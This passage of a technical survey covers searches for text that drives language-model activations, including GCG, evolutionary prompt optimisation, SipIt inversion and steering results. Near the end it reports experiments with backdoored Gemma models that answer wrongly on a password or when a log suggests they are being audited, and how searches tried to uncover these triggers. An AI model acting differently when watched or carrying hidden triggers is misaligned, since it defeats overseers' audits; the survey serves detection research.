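Baeumel and colleagues raise another possibility, that the optimised vectors are adversarial inputs. Gradient ascent may have found peaks in parts of the space that have no interpretation, as it does on images when nothing restricts the search. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* points out that training on real tokens does not teach a model about the vectors between those tokens' embeddings.

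Research on images shows how misleading such peaks can be. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered an image classifier so that activation maximisation gave almost the same picture for all 512 units in a layer, without changing the classifier's accuracy on real photographs. They added a term to each unit that is zero unless the activation rises above anything real photographs produce. An optimised image pushes the activation past that level, and the search then follows the added term instead of the unit's normal behaviour.

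Nobody tampered with BERT in this way, but with a 33-fold gap, a neuron could still behave differently above its normal range. Geirhos and colleagues also tested ordinary classifiers and found that optimised images mostly activate different units in the intermediate layers than real photographs do.

Higher activation did not produce better explanations in a test with people, either. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, 2020) reports that participants who saw real images that strongly activate a unit correctly identified 92% of the time which of two new images would activate it. They did considerably worse with optimised images.

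A vector far from any real word can still carry meaning. In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) trained a single matrix to turn a speech recogniser's output into input vectors for Gemma 2 2B, whose weights stayed fixed. The vectors' similarity to the nearest token was typically 0.12 to 0.135, about the same as for the optimised vectors in BERT. The model could still transcribe clear speech from them with a word error rate of 3.24%.

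A vector can also be very effective because it disrupts the model's normal processing. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised a single input vector to make Llama 3.1 8B reproduce a given passage. The model could then predict at least 99% of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens. The vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty about the passage, whereas one token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,256 conveys at most 17 bits.

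In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that placing such a vector before a text lowers the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and almost destroys its ability to generate answers. They also found that searches from the same starting point with different learning rates reach equally good vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If BERT's neurons behave similarly, an optimised vector is only one of many possible answers, and it would be hard to call any of them the neuron's meaning.

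Baeumel and colleagues published their optimised vectors, so others could run the test of Geirhos and colleagues on BERT. This would mean checking whether a vector activates the same neurons in earlier layers as the words that most activate the target neuron. Baeumel's team also tried penalties that pull the vectors towards real words, and early results suggest that this makes them more similar to words.

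### Longer texts

The 3% figure applies to single words, but BERT learned from whole passages, and the words around a token can change a neuron's activation. In *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2021) found that a few output neurons in BERT's later layers regularly take values more than six standard deviations from the mean. *Quantizable Transformers* (2023) links over 97% of these outliers in the last layers to the closing marker, full stops and commas. Baeumel and colleagues measured activations only at the position of a lone word, so they may have missed much of the natural range of these neurons.

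In other models, longer texts can produce higher activations than those found in a corpus. One neuron in Pythia 12B responds to "for example". Thompson and colleagues found texts with a cross-entropy of 4 that activated it 1 to 1.5 units more than corpus passages with the same cross-entropy.

There are too many longer texts to try them all, though, so a low activation could again be due to either the search or the vocabulary. Cardoso and colleagues compared two searches for texts of about ten tokens on 486 sparse autoencoder latents. One found the more activating text for 70.4% of the latents, and the other for the remaining 29.6%. So for every latent, one search missed a better text that the other found, and both may have missed even better ones.

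A longer input also gives gradient ascent more vectors to adjust, so the best vectors would probably reach higher activations too. The share that real text can reach could therefore be higher or lower than 3%. Baeumel and colleagues leave this to future work.

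## Can any text reproduce a given activation vector?

A search can aim at a whole activation vector instead of the highest value of one unit. In activation matching, the search starts with a target vector a* and looks for a text x whose own activation vector, a(x), comes as close to it as possible. The usual measure is the squared distance

L(x) = ‖a(x) − a*‖²

which squares the difference in every coordinate and adds up the results. It is zero only if all the coordinates agree.

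Expanding the square shows how matching relates to maximising:

L(x) = ‖a(x)‖² − 2 a(x)·a* + ‖a*‖²

The last term is constant. Activation maximisation along the target's direction would use only the middle term, which rewards activations that extend far in that direction. The first term penalises length, so the search can't keep improving its score by making the activation larger. In a space of 5,120 dimensions, maximising along one direction leaves the activation free to vary in the other 5,119, while matching constrains all 5,120.

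Matching also has a known best value, an error of zero, while the highest possible activation is usually unknown. If a matching search stops above zero, it is still unclear whether a better text exists.

### Targets that come from real text

If a real text produced the target, that text has a loss of zero. The earlier vocabulary of A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.3) shows how much this helps the search. Maximising 4xy led a softmax search to an even mixture of A and B, and rounding that mixture to a token gave an activation of zero. If the target is instead the embedding of C, the even mixture has a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05, and only C has a loss of zero. The loss is also a convex function of the weights, so it has no false minimum where gradient descent could get stuck, and the search moves towards C even without noise.

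If the target is (0.5, 0.5) instead, the mixture has a loss of zero, but no search over tokens can get below 0.05, the loss of the best token, C.

Deeper in a model, the loss is no longer convex, so a search can get stuck even when a perfect match exists.

### Recovering a sentence from BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler tried this easier problem after their search for highly activating sentences gave unpredictable results. They ran BERT on a target sentence and saved the activations of one layer. They then started from a random sentence of the same length and used the same search to minimise the difference between its activations and the saved ones. They repeated this for every layer with the same target sentence.

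The search worked comparatively well, and best in the early layers. This is probably because an early activation still depends mostly on the token at its position, so a wrong token causes a large error there, and the gradient at that position shows which token is wrong. Activations in later layers contain more information from the rest of the sentence.

The errors in later layers varied by word. Commas and the words "for" and "and" became seemingly random tokens fairly early. "Duties", "include" and "sites" became "interests", "reflect" and "venues" in some layers, which roughly preserves the meaning. A few words stayed correct in every layer. Bäuerle and Wexler concluded that the words lost early matter less to BERT.

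That is plausible, since a word that hardly changes the activations hardly changes the loss. But this was one sentence, and they reported which words came back, not how far the activations remained from the target. A wrong word could mean that the substitute produces almost the same activations, or that the search got stuck far from the target.

They also tried a target that no sentence had produced. They collected activations for "he" and "she", trained a linear classifier to separate them, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary. They then shifted a pronoun's activation along that direction, left the activations at all other positions unchanged, and ran the reconstruction again. In an example from layer four, the search changed "her" to "his" elsewhere in the sentence, even though the target at that position was still the original activation. It did not replace words such as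 "baseball" with anything stereotypically female or male.

This target was inconsistent because the activations at the other positions still contained some information about the original pronoun. The search had to balance the error at one position against errors at others, and changing "her" was apparently part of the best compromise it found.

### Random directions in Pythia 12B

Thompson and colleagues moved further from real text by using random directions as targets. They drew 50 directions at each of seven layers of Pythia 12B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 coordinates. For each of the 350 directions, they searched for a 12-token prompt whose activation extends as far along it as possible. This search maximises a single number rather than matching a whole vector. But training has not shaped these directions as it shapes neurons, so the test shows how far text can push the model's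 activations in an arbitrary direction.

They normalised the activations first, so that a prompt could not score well just by producing a longer vector. They then compared three methods: 1,024 prompts of random tokens, the best passages from 100 million tokens of the Pile (a large collection of text), and their own search over real tokens. Some directions are much easier to align with than others, so they converted every alignment a into a z-score,

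z = (a − μ)/σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation over the random prompts for that direction.

The search reached the highest alignments when it had no fluency limit. Thompson and colleagues then counted only search results with a cross-entropy below 6, which is about the upper end of ordinary text (twelve-token passages from the Pile average 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1). Under this limit, the corpus passages did slightly better than the search, but the results were broadly similar. The search's advantage therefore came from text that people would be unlikely to write. Still, prompts about as fluent as the Pile fell only three standard deviations short of the best alignment.

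A z-score measures how unusual an alignment is, but not how good it is. To compare their search with chance, Thompson and colleagues estimate that it would take a trillion random draws to get a result 7.5 standard deviations above the mean (for a normal distribution, it is closer to 30 trillion). Such a result is still a poor alignment. If the normalisation gives every activation vector a length of √5,120, or about 71.6, its typical component along a random direction is 1. One standard deviation is then at most about 1 on average, so 7.5 of them correspond to a cosine similarity of roughly 7.5/71.6, or 0.10. That is an angle of about 84 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no alignment.

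### Different prompts give different activations

The map from texts to activation vectors is injective if different texts always produce different vectors, in which case at most one text can reproduce a given vector. It is surjective if every vector in the activation space has at least one text that produces it.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, the probability that any two different prompts produce the same activation vector at their last tokens is zero. In other words, the function from prompts to these activations is almost surely injective. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, in which each activation depends only on the current token and those before it, so it does not apply to BERT. It assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum prompt length, starting weights drawn from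 a continuous distribution such as a normal one, and training by a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Every component must also be real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it exactly around each point, as is true of common activation functions such as GELU.

A model with a single weight w, whose output on an input x is x² − wx, illustrates the proof. Its outputs on the inputs 1 and 3 are 1 − w and 9 − 3w, which are equal only if w = 4. A weight drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly 4.

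For a transformer with weights θ and two prompts s and s′, the corresponding quantity is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

where r is the activation vector at the last token. Because every component is analytic, h is analytic too. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper. To rule out the first case, one needs a single choice of weights for which the two prompts give different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, one can switch off everything except the embeddings. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, to copy the first differing token to the end. Random starting weights therefore almost surely avoid the bad set for this pair, and since the number of pairs is finite, they avoid it for all pairs at once.

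The weights still avoid the bad set after any finite number of training steps. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights but almost never flattens a region with volume into one with no volume, so the weights keep a continuous distribution.

The theorem does not hold exactly on a real computer, because numbers there have limited precision. GPT-2 Small's activation vector at the last token has 768 coordinates, so at 16 bits each it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 2¹²⁴⁹⁴ prompts of 800 tokens, so some of those prompts must share an activation vector.

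Anyone is unlikely to find two prompts with the same activations by chance. Nikolaou and colleagues compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no matches in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting prompts, about 343 billion pairs for Gemma 3 1B. They again found no matches. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found a modest number of matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models after rounding the activations to 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers, but none at 8 bits.

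### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Injectivity means that only one prompt produces a given natural activation, but it doesn't provide a way to find that prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm for finding it, SipIt, which needs one layer's activations at every position.

SipIt relies on each activation depending only on the token at its position and the tokens before it. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces it. With that token fixed, the second activation depends only on the second token, and so on. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V, this takes at most T × V tries. For 20 tokens in GPT-2, that is about a million tries, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

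Nikolaou and colleagues ran SipIt on 100 prompts of 20 tokens in GPT-2 Small, ten of them made of random tokens, and recovered every token. SipIt took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to decide which tokens to try first, and 65 minutes when it tried them in random order. They also ran HardPrompts, a 2023 method that uses gradients to adjust the whole prompt at once and repeatedly rounds to the nearest tokens. It took 102 minutes per prompt and recovered nothing.

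The gradient was very useful in SipIt's search. In a version of Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SipIt tried only about 270 of the 128,255 tokens per position before finding the right one. The gradient was much less useful in the search that Cardoso and colleagues studied, but SipIt's problem is easier. It looks for one token at a time and has thousands of target numbers to compare against, and a real token is known to match them.

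SipIt also finds the right token when the target contains small errors, as long as the error at each position is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate activations. However, it cannot recover the prompt from the last activation alone. The theorem guarantees that this one vector identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from it to future work.

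These results suggest another interpretation of the BERT reconstruction. In GPT-2 Small, the smallest distance between the activations of different prompts typically grows with depth, so late layers still encode the words. If BERT is similar, its activations still encoded the commas and function words, and the search failed to recover them because they had too little effect on the loss.

### Shifted activations

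Researchers often change a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its activations as it runs. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that almost surely no prompt can produce the resulting activations without steering.

The argument is simplest for a random steering vector v added to a single activation. A model with a limited prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts, so those prompts produce only finitely many activation vectors. The shifted activation matches another prompt's activation only if v equals the difference between that activation and the original one. There are finitely many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has zero probability of equaling one of them.

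In practice, steering vectors are not drawn at random but commonly computed by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one set's average activation from the other's. The vector then depends on the same weights as the activations it shifts, so this dependence could in principle make a steered activation match another prompt's activation. Steering is also usually applied at every position, so earlier shifts affect later activations. Mishra and colleagues address this by adapting the proof of Nikolaou and colleagues. The steering vector is an analytic function of the weights, so the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation is analytic too. It is then enough to construct one set of weights for which the distance is not zero.

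Their construction assumes that the prompts in the contrasting sets vary in length and that no position holds the same token throughout a set. They consider this realistic. Strictly, this assumption is false for many chat models, whose prompts all start with the same marker token. The proof looks repairable, because it needs only one suitable set of weights and there are many to choose from.

One can also force a match at one position by choosing v to be the difference between two activations. Mishra and colleagues prove that the activations at the next position will then almost surely differ.

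The experiments covered three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using two steering vectors and ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations but failed on steered activations at the first token, for every model and prompt. Taking the closest token at each position anyway usually gave the original prompt, even with strong steering, and that prompt produced the ordinary, unsteered response.

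SipIt can find only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried putting up to 64 worked examples of the steered behaviour before the prompt. In Llama 3.2 1B, longer prefixes made the steered kind of response more common but moved the activations further from the steered ones. In another test, they told the model to copy out a steered response. The model copied it word for word, but its activations still differed from the steered ones. A prompt can evidently produce the same output as steering while producing different activations.

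The theorem rules out only exact equality. Adding a random vector of length 0.000001 to an ordinary prompt's activation gives, with probability one, a vector that no prompt produces exactly, even though the original prompt's activation is only 0.000001 away. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can come. Their experiments give some evidence that the prompts they tried were not close, but they could try only a tiny fraction of all prompts.

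The obstacle is the vocabulary and not the network. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that GPT-style transformers are surjective if the input can be any sequence of vectors. Each block in such a model computes

y = x + f(LN(x))

where LN rescales its input to a standard size and f is continuous. To reach a given y, one needs an x equal to y − f(LN(x)). Since LN always returns vectors of limited size, f(LN(x)) cannot exceed some length R. The rule that replaces x with y − f(LN(x)) therefore sends every point within R of y to another point within R of y. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule of this kind leaves at least one point where it is, and that point is the input we need. (LN must be continuous for this version of the argument, which the small constant that software adds to its denominator ensures.) Repeating the argument block by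 block gives an input for the whole stack. So the largest of the three sets of inputs compared earlier, arbitrary vectors, can produce any activation vector in such a model, while real tokens can produce only a finite number.

### How close can a short prompt come?

A rough count gives a limit on closeness for short prompts. It is this reference's own argument and comes from none of the papers above. Take the setting of Thompson and colleagues, with 12 tokens, a vocabulary of about 50,000 and activations in 5,120 dimensions. The number of possible prompts is

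50,000¹² ≈ 2¹⁸⁷

and each produces one activation vector at its last token in a given layer.

Suppose that we want every possible direction to have a prompt within 60 degrees of it. The directions within 60 degrees of a given prompt's activation form a cap on a sphere. The part of a ball of radius 1 that lies in these directions fits inside a smaller ball of radius sin 60°, or about 0.866. In 5,120 dimensions, volume grows with the 5,120th power of the radius, so the cap covers at most

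0.866⁵¹²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁰⁶²

of the sphere. Covering all directions therefore takes at least 2¹⁰⁶² prompts. The true number is higher because the caps have to overlap to leave no gaps, and *Covering spheres with spheres* derives bounds on how much overlap is necessary. Even with no overlap, 12-token prompts come within 60 degrees of at most one direction in 2⁸⁷⁵.

An activation at 60 degrees to the target is a poor match. If the angle between them is α, the squared distance is at least sin²α times the target's squared length, whatever the length of the activation. At 60 degrees, the loss is therefore at least 75% of what an activation of all zeros would give.

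The same formula shows that fewer than one direction in 20 has any 12-token prompt within 77 degrees. For the rest, even the best prompt removes at most 5% of the loss. The estimate of 84 degrees for the random directions in Pythia is consistent with this limit, which suggests that poor alignment there need not result from a poor search.

Longer prompts relax the limit. If their activations were spread out as efficiently as possible, there would be enough 69-token prompts to cover all directions to within 60 degrees, and enough 165-token prompts to cover them to within 45 degrees. The activations are not spread out that efficiently, so having enough prompts does not guarantee a match, though having too few can rule one out.

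*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) uses a related argument to bound what a model can write. If the model cannot distinguish inputs closer together than ε, and the input vectors have length at most r, then m input vectors of d numbers each can produce at most (1 + 2r/ε)^(dm) different outputs. This holds even for inputs that are not real tokens. The maximum length at which the model can still produce every possible sequence therefore grows at most in proportion to the length of the prompt.

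### Natural activations fill little of the space

The count treats all directions in the 5,120-dimensional space as equally worth reaching, but activations from real text occupy only a small part of that space. Researchers measure this with the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways an activation can vary among its near neighbours. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the intrinsic dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in six models with 768 to 2,048 dimensions. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) reports values from 5 to 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 dimensions.

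In 22 dimensions, the same formula requires only 24 directions to cover every direction to within 60 degrees, and a single token offers 50,000 choices. So the count rules out almost nothing for targets in the region that real text occupies. This comparison is loose, because the intrinsic dimension describes small neighbourhoods, and a curved surface with few dimensions can still wind through many more. The count is most relevant to random directions, and perhaps to vectors that gradient ascent has pushed far from natural activations, such as the ones Baeumel and colleagues found for BERT's neurons.

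A steered activation is a less extreme target, since it is a natural activation plus a difference between averages of natural activations. Changing the model's behaviour may also not require an exact match. For a vector that makes a model answer in German, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (Akar, 2026) minimised the squared distance to the target over real tokens and reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly. It used free embeddings as the upper limit on how closely any added input could match the target.

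## How do newer methods search without relaxing the vocabulary?

A search can use gradients while giving the model only real text, not mixtures of tokens. It uses the gradient to guess which tokens might be better, then runs the model to check each guess. Most recent searches for text that activates a language model's units work this way, and many build on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

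### One round of GCG

The search starts from any text of the chosen length, such as random tokens, and repeats five steps.

1. Write the current text as a table of one-hot vectors, X.
2. Run the model on it and backpropagate from the unit's activation to X. This gives one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest numbers.
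4. Make a batch of new texts. Each is a copy of the current text in which a random token from the shortlist replaces the token at one random position.
5. Run the model on every new text and keep the one with the highest activation.

Thompson and colleagues searched for 12-token texts, using a shortlist of k = 512 tokens for each position. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, there are about 600,000 ways to change one token in such a text. The shortlists reduce these to 6,144, and each round tests 32 of them.

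The toy vocabulary of *cat*, *dog*, *ran* and *sat* shows what the gradient contributes. The unit multiplies the two numbers of an embedding. The current text is the single word *dog*, whose embedding is (3, 1), so the activation is 3. The gradient is 1 along the first number and 3 along the second.

| Replacement | Embedding | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *cat* | (2, 1) | −1 | −1 |
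| *ran* | (0, 4) | +6 | −3 |
| *sat* | (1, 5) | +10 | +2 |

With a shortlist of two, the search tests *sat* and *ran*. *Ran* lowers the activation, so the search moves to *sat*, the best word. The bad estimate for *ran* wastes one run of the model. With the straight-through estimator, it would have changed the scores.

But the search can't test a token that isn't on the shortlist. If the current word is *ran*, the gradient ranks *dog* first, *cat* second and *sat* third. A shortlist of two would leave out *sat*, the best word, and the search could reach it only by switching to *dog* first and then to *sat* in the next round.

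The techniques that GCG combines are older than GCG. Cardoso and colleagues trace the gradient estimate to a 2018 paper by Ebrahimi and colleagues. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used the estimate to find prompts that make a model classify text correctly. Their search made a shortlist of tokens for one position and tested each of them. They note that making the shortlist takes about as much computation as one forward and backward pass through the model, so the tests take up nearly all the computation.

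Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, tried to improve the guess by averaging the gradient over several tokens at the same position. In the toy example, averaging the slopes at all four words ranks them in the right order. But in the earlier vocabulary of A, B and C with the activation 4xy, the average slope still ranks C last, although C is the best token.

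### What testing real tokens changes

Both the softmax search and the plain straight-through estimator failed on that second vocabulary. GCG starts with the same misleading gradient. At A, the gradient predicts a gain of 4 for B and 1.2 for C, so with a shortlist of one, GCG would alternate forever between A and B, which both have an activation of zero. With a shortlist of two, it tests both B and C and picks C, which has an activation of 0.72, so the improvement comes entirely from the tests.

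GCG also has no temperature to set. It measures every activation on real text instead of a mixture of tokens, so there is no rounding step at the end that could lower the activation it found.

In exchange, it changes only one token per round, while a Gumbel-softmax search adjusts the scores at all positions at once. Replacing a 12-token text therefore takes at least 12 rounds. Changing one token at a time can also cause the "hot dog" problem, in which "ice cream" has the highest activation but replacing either word of "hot dog" alone lowers the activation. In the version of the method that Thompson and colleagues print, the best new text replaces the current one even if its activation is lower, so the search could pass through "ice dog" and reach "ice cream" in the next round. In a longer text, though, one of the new texts will usually contain a harmless change somewhere else, and the search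 will select that text over one that temporarily lowers the activation.

### Evolutionary prompt optimisation

Nothing in GCG favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues added this in evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), which maximises

L_λ(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) × Σ_i H(m(t_≤i), t_i+1)

Here f(t) is the unit's activation on the text t, n is the number of tokens, and H measures how surprising each token is to the language model m, given the tokens before it. The second term is therefore λ times the cross-entropy of the text.

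The best value of λ depends on the unit and on how readable a researcher wants the text to be, and it can't be chosen reliably in advance. EPO therefore uses eight values at once, spaced between 0.1 and 10, and keeps one text for each. In every round, it uses the GCG steps to produce 32 new texts from each of the eight. For each λ, it then selects from all 256 new texts the one that scores highest under the formula with that λ. EPO can select the same text for several values of λ, and forbidding this made the results substantially worse. GCG is the special case with one text and λ = 0.

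Three texts from a run on a neuron in layer 12 of Pythia 12B show how the choice works.

| Text | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.4 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KESTON has not escaped entirely un | 4.61 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| TeV. Yet our own modest sum was not entirely escaped un | 6.00 | 6.5 | 5.4 | 3.4 | −0.5 |
| WESTINGTON ration per-It hardware not escaped entirely un | 6.75 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 3.3 | −1.9 |

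The third text is chosen at the lowest λ, the second at the middle one and the first at the highest. Together the texts approximate a Pareto frontier, a set in which no text is both more activating and more fluent than another. Comparing texts along the frontier can also suggest what the neuron responds to. All three contain "not", "escaped" and "entirely" and end with the fragment "un". But texts from one run may share words because they descend from the same earlier text.

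Thompson and colleagues found that both GCG and EPO often get stuck. For example, when a word is made of two tokens, replacing either token alone ruins the word and makes the text much less fluent, even if replacing both would improve the text. To get unstuck, EPO restarts every 30 rounds by drawing a random λ between 0.667 and 6, keeping the best text for that value and discarding the rest. Ten rounds later, the texts are typically better than before the restart at every level of fluency.

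The length of the shortlist involves a similar trade-off. With 32 tokens per position instead of 512, the search settled faster but on much less fluent text. Thompson and colleagues suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it later, but they did not test this.

### The "example" neuron

Even with restarts, EPO's results varied between runs. Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on the neuron in layer 10 that responds to "for example", starting each run with different random tokens. The highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Counting only texts with a cross-entropy below 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6.

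The weak runs could mislead a researcher about what the neuron does. Activations above 5 almost always come from phrases related to examples, but many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5. A run that stops at 2.4 therefore probably returns a text unrelated to examples, and nothing in the result shows that the search fell short. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the search, but 60 runs at about 200 seconds each take more than three hours for a single neuron.

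The successful runs found a wide range of triggers for the neuron, including "i.e.", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish word "ejemplo". The neuron also responds strongly to several such phrases in a row, as in "ie example, if" (6.71) and "for EX'd example" (8.85). These combinations would be very hard to find in a corpus because people rarely write them. Thompson and colleagues infer that the neuron detects several phrases and adds up the evidence. However, the texts also differ in all their other words, so the inference would be stronger with a controlled comparison that puts the phrases into the same sentence, alone and together.

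EPO also found texts that activated a neuron in layer 3 more strongly than the best corpus passage, which reached 4.6. The texts contained words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:", and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues could not work out what connects them.

### Searching for sparse autoencoder latents

Thompson and colleagues suggested sparse autoencoder latents as the next target, because each should respond to fewer unrelated things than a neuron does. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 Small and the first version of Gemma 2B in *Evolutionary Prompt Optimization for SAE Feature Visualization* (2024). For a GPT-2 latent that responds to text about legalising drugs, EPO found a mostly readable prompt that activated the latent more than anything in about 3 million tokens of corpus text.

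They changed how the search makes new texts. Each replacement token had to be plausible after the preceding token, according to the language model's predictions. In a fifth of cases, the search ignored the gradient. It could also replace several tokens at once or swap tokens between positions. One run tested about 768,000 texts of 20 tokens and took around five minutes.

The search had two problems because of what it measured. Fragments such as "increa" and "secon" kept appearing at the start of texts, because the model gives them a high probability right after the marker that opens every input. Putting the usual opening of a chat message before the text solved this. The search also maximised how far the model's activation extends along a latent's direction, which is not quite the same as the latent's own activation. Some texts therefore contained tokens that score well on this measure but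 probably don't activate the latent.

ContextBench, which Graham and colleagues published in 2025 and revised in 2026, tests such searches more systematically. They picked 205 latents by hand from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, so that the set includes rare and common latents, latents for one word and for many words, and latents for single tokens and for whole passages. A method scores its highest activation divided by the highest in a corpus, and only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9 count. (Below 3, a text is often one word repeated.)

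They also built two variants of EPO that can change many tokens at once. Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts, ranked by activation, and asks it to write new ones in natural language. EPO-Inpainting instead works out which tokens contribute most to the activation, every 15 rounds. It keeps the top quarter and a random selection of the others unchanged, then has LLaDA, a language model that can fill gaps using the text on both sides, rewrite the rest. Both variants add the new texts to the search, which continues to edit them token by token.

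The detailed results cover 102 latents in Gemma 2 2B. On average, EPO's fluent texts reached 3.1 times the highest activation found in the corpus, compared with 3.6 times for EPO-Assist and 3.8 times for EPO-Inpainting. The variants' advantage over plain EPO is somewhat uncertain. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of latents, with a 95% confidence interval from 50.5% to 69.6%, and EPO-Assist did so on 57%, with an interval that includes 50%.

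GPT-4o did much worse on its own, averaging 0.45, even though it was given a description of each latent and its best corpus examples. Some descriptions were misleading. For one latent that mostly responds to the number "1", GPT-4o followed the description and failed, while the EPO searches, which had no description, found texts with high activations.

The methods ranked differently on a task where the answer is easier to guess. They had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a model would predict a given word at the end. GPT-4o beat EPO on 87.5% of the stories. EPO often took shortcuts. To make the model call a healthcare plan "rash", it put "shingles" into the story. In 8 of 20 stories that Graham and colleagues checked by hand, it inserted the target word itself.

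### When partial progress earns nothing

Graham and colleagues also tested whether a search can discover a hidden trigger. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B to answer science questions wrongly whenever the text contained a password, which was "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". They did not give the search the password, and its only objective was to make wrong answers more likely.

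EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 attempts per method, EPO succeeded two or three times and GCG once, which is too few to rank them. Neither method found the two-token or three-token password.

Graham and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any reward before the password is complete. In a simple model of the problem, let a be 1 if the text contains the password's first token and 0 if not, let b be the same for the second token, and suppose that the effect on the answers is a × b. If the text contains neither token, adding one leaves the product at zero, so no test reveals any progress. The gradient doesn't help either, because the slope with respect to a is b, which is zero. The search would have to find both tokens at once, and Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens allows some 65 billion pairs. If the effect were a + b + ab, each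 token would help by itself, and the search could find them one after the other.

Relaxing the vocabulary would hardly solve this. In an even mixture of the whole vocabulary, each password token has a share of 1/256,000, so the slope for the other password token is about 0.000004, far too small to detect among the effects of the rest of the vocabulary.

Choosing a better target can help more than improving the search method. In another test, a larger version of Gemma gave wrong answers when a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. EPO never produced a convincing log when it searched for text that caused wrong answers. Graham and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to detect the trigger from the model's activations and had EPO maximise the classifier's output. The resulting texts made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. An activation inside the model can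 rise gradually as a text becomes more like the trigger, so the search can detect partial progress. But training the classifier required examples of the trigger, so this method could not have discovered an unknown one.

### ADAPT

GCG depends heavily on where it starts, and its gradient is often wrong. Cardoso and colleagues designed their method, ADAPT, to address both weaknesses.

ADAPT chooses its starting texts with a beam search. The search begins with single tokens, extends each text with tokens that the language model considers likely, and keeps the 30 texts with the highest activations at each length. ADAPT runs three of these searches independently so that they explore different regions. New tokens can go in the middle of a text as well as at the end. ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, so for a latent that responds to one word, a search that could only add to the end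 would keep repeating that word, though changing the words before it might work better.

The ten best texts then go through 25 rounds of editing. In each round, ADAPT chooses at random whether to take replacement tokens from the gradient's shortlist, as in GCG, or from the language model's predictions. Some places are not open to competition between starting groups, so one early success can't crowd out the rest.

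Cardoso and colleagues compared four methods on 486 latents, 81 from each of six layers of Gemma 2 2B. BEAST is a beam search that doesn't use gradients. The last column gives the share of latents for which the first method found text that activated the latent more strongly.

| First method | Second method | First method ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | BEAST | 84.0% |
| ADAPT | EPO | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | GCG | 70.4% |
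| GCG | EPO | 63.2% |
| GCG | BEAST | 56.4% |
| BEAST | EPO | 50.2% |

GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. They also tended to fail on different latents, which helps explain why combining them worked. The results may somewhat overstate ADAPT's advantage, because Cardoso and colleagues designed it after seeing the older methods fail on latents of this kind, and ran those methods with default settings.

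### How good are the gradient's guesses?

Cardoso and colleagues used 50 of these latents to test whether a token's gradient rank predicts if it will help, and found that it hardly does. They took the texts that GCG had held during its search and tried new replacements in them. The helpful replacements were spread almost evenly across the 1,024 shortlisted ranks, so a token ranked 900th was nearly as likely to help as one ranked tenth, though not by as much.

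The gradient can still roughly separate promising tokens from unpromising ones, though it can't put the promising ones in order. The top 1,024 tokens are only 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary, and when Cardoso and colleagues drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements came from tokens with better gradient ranks.

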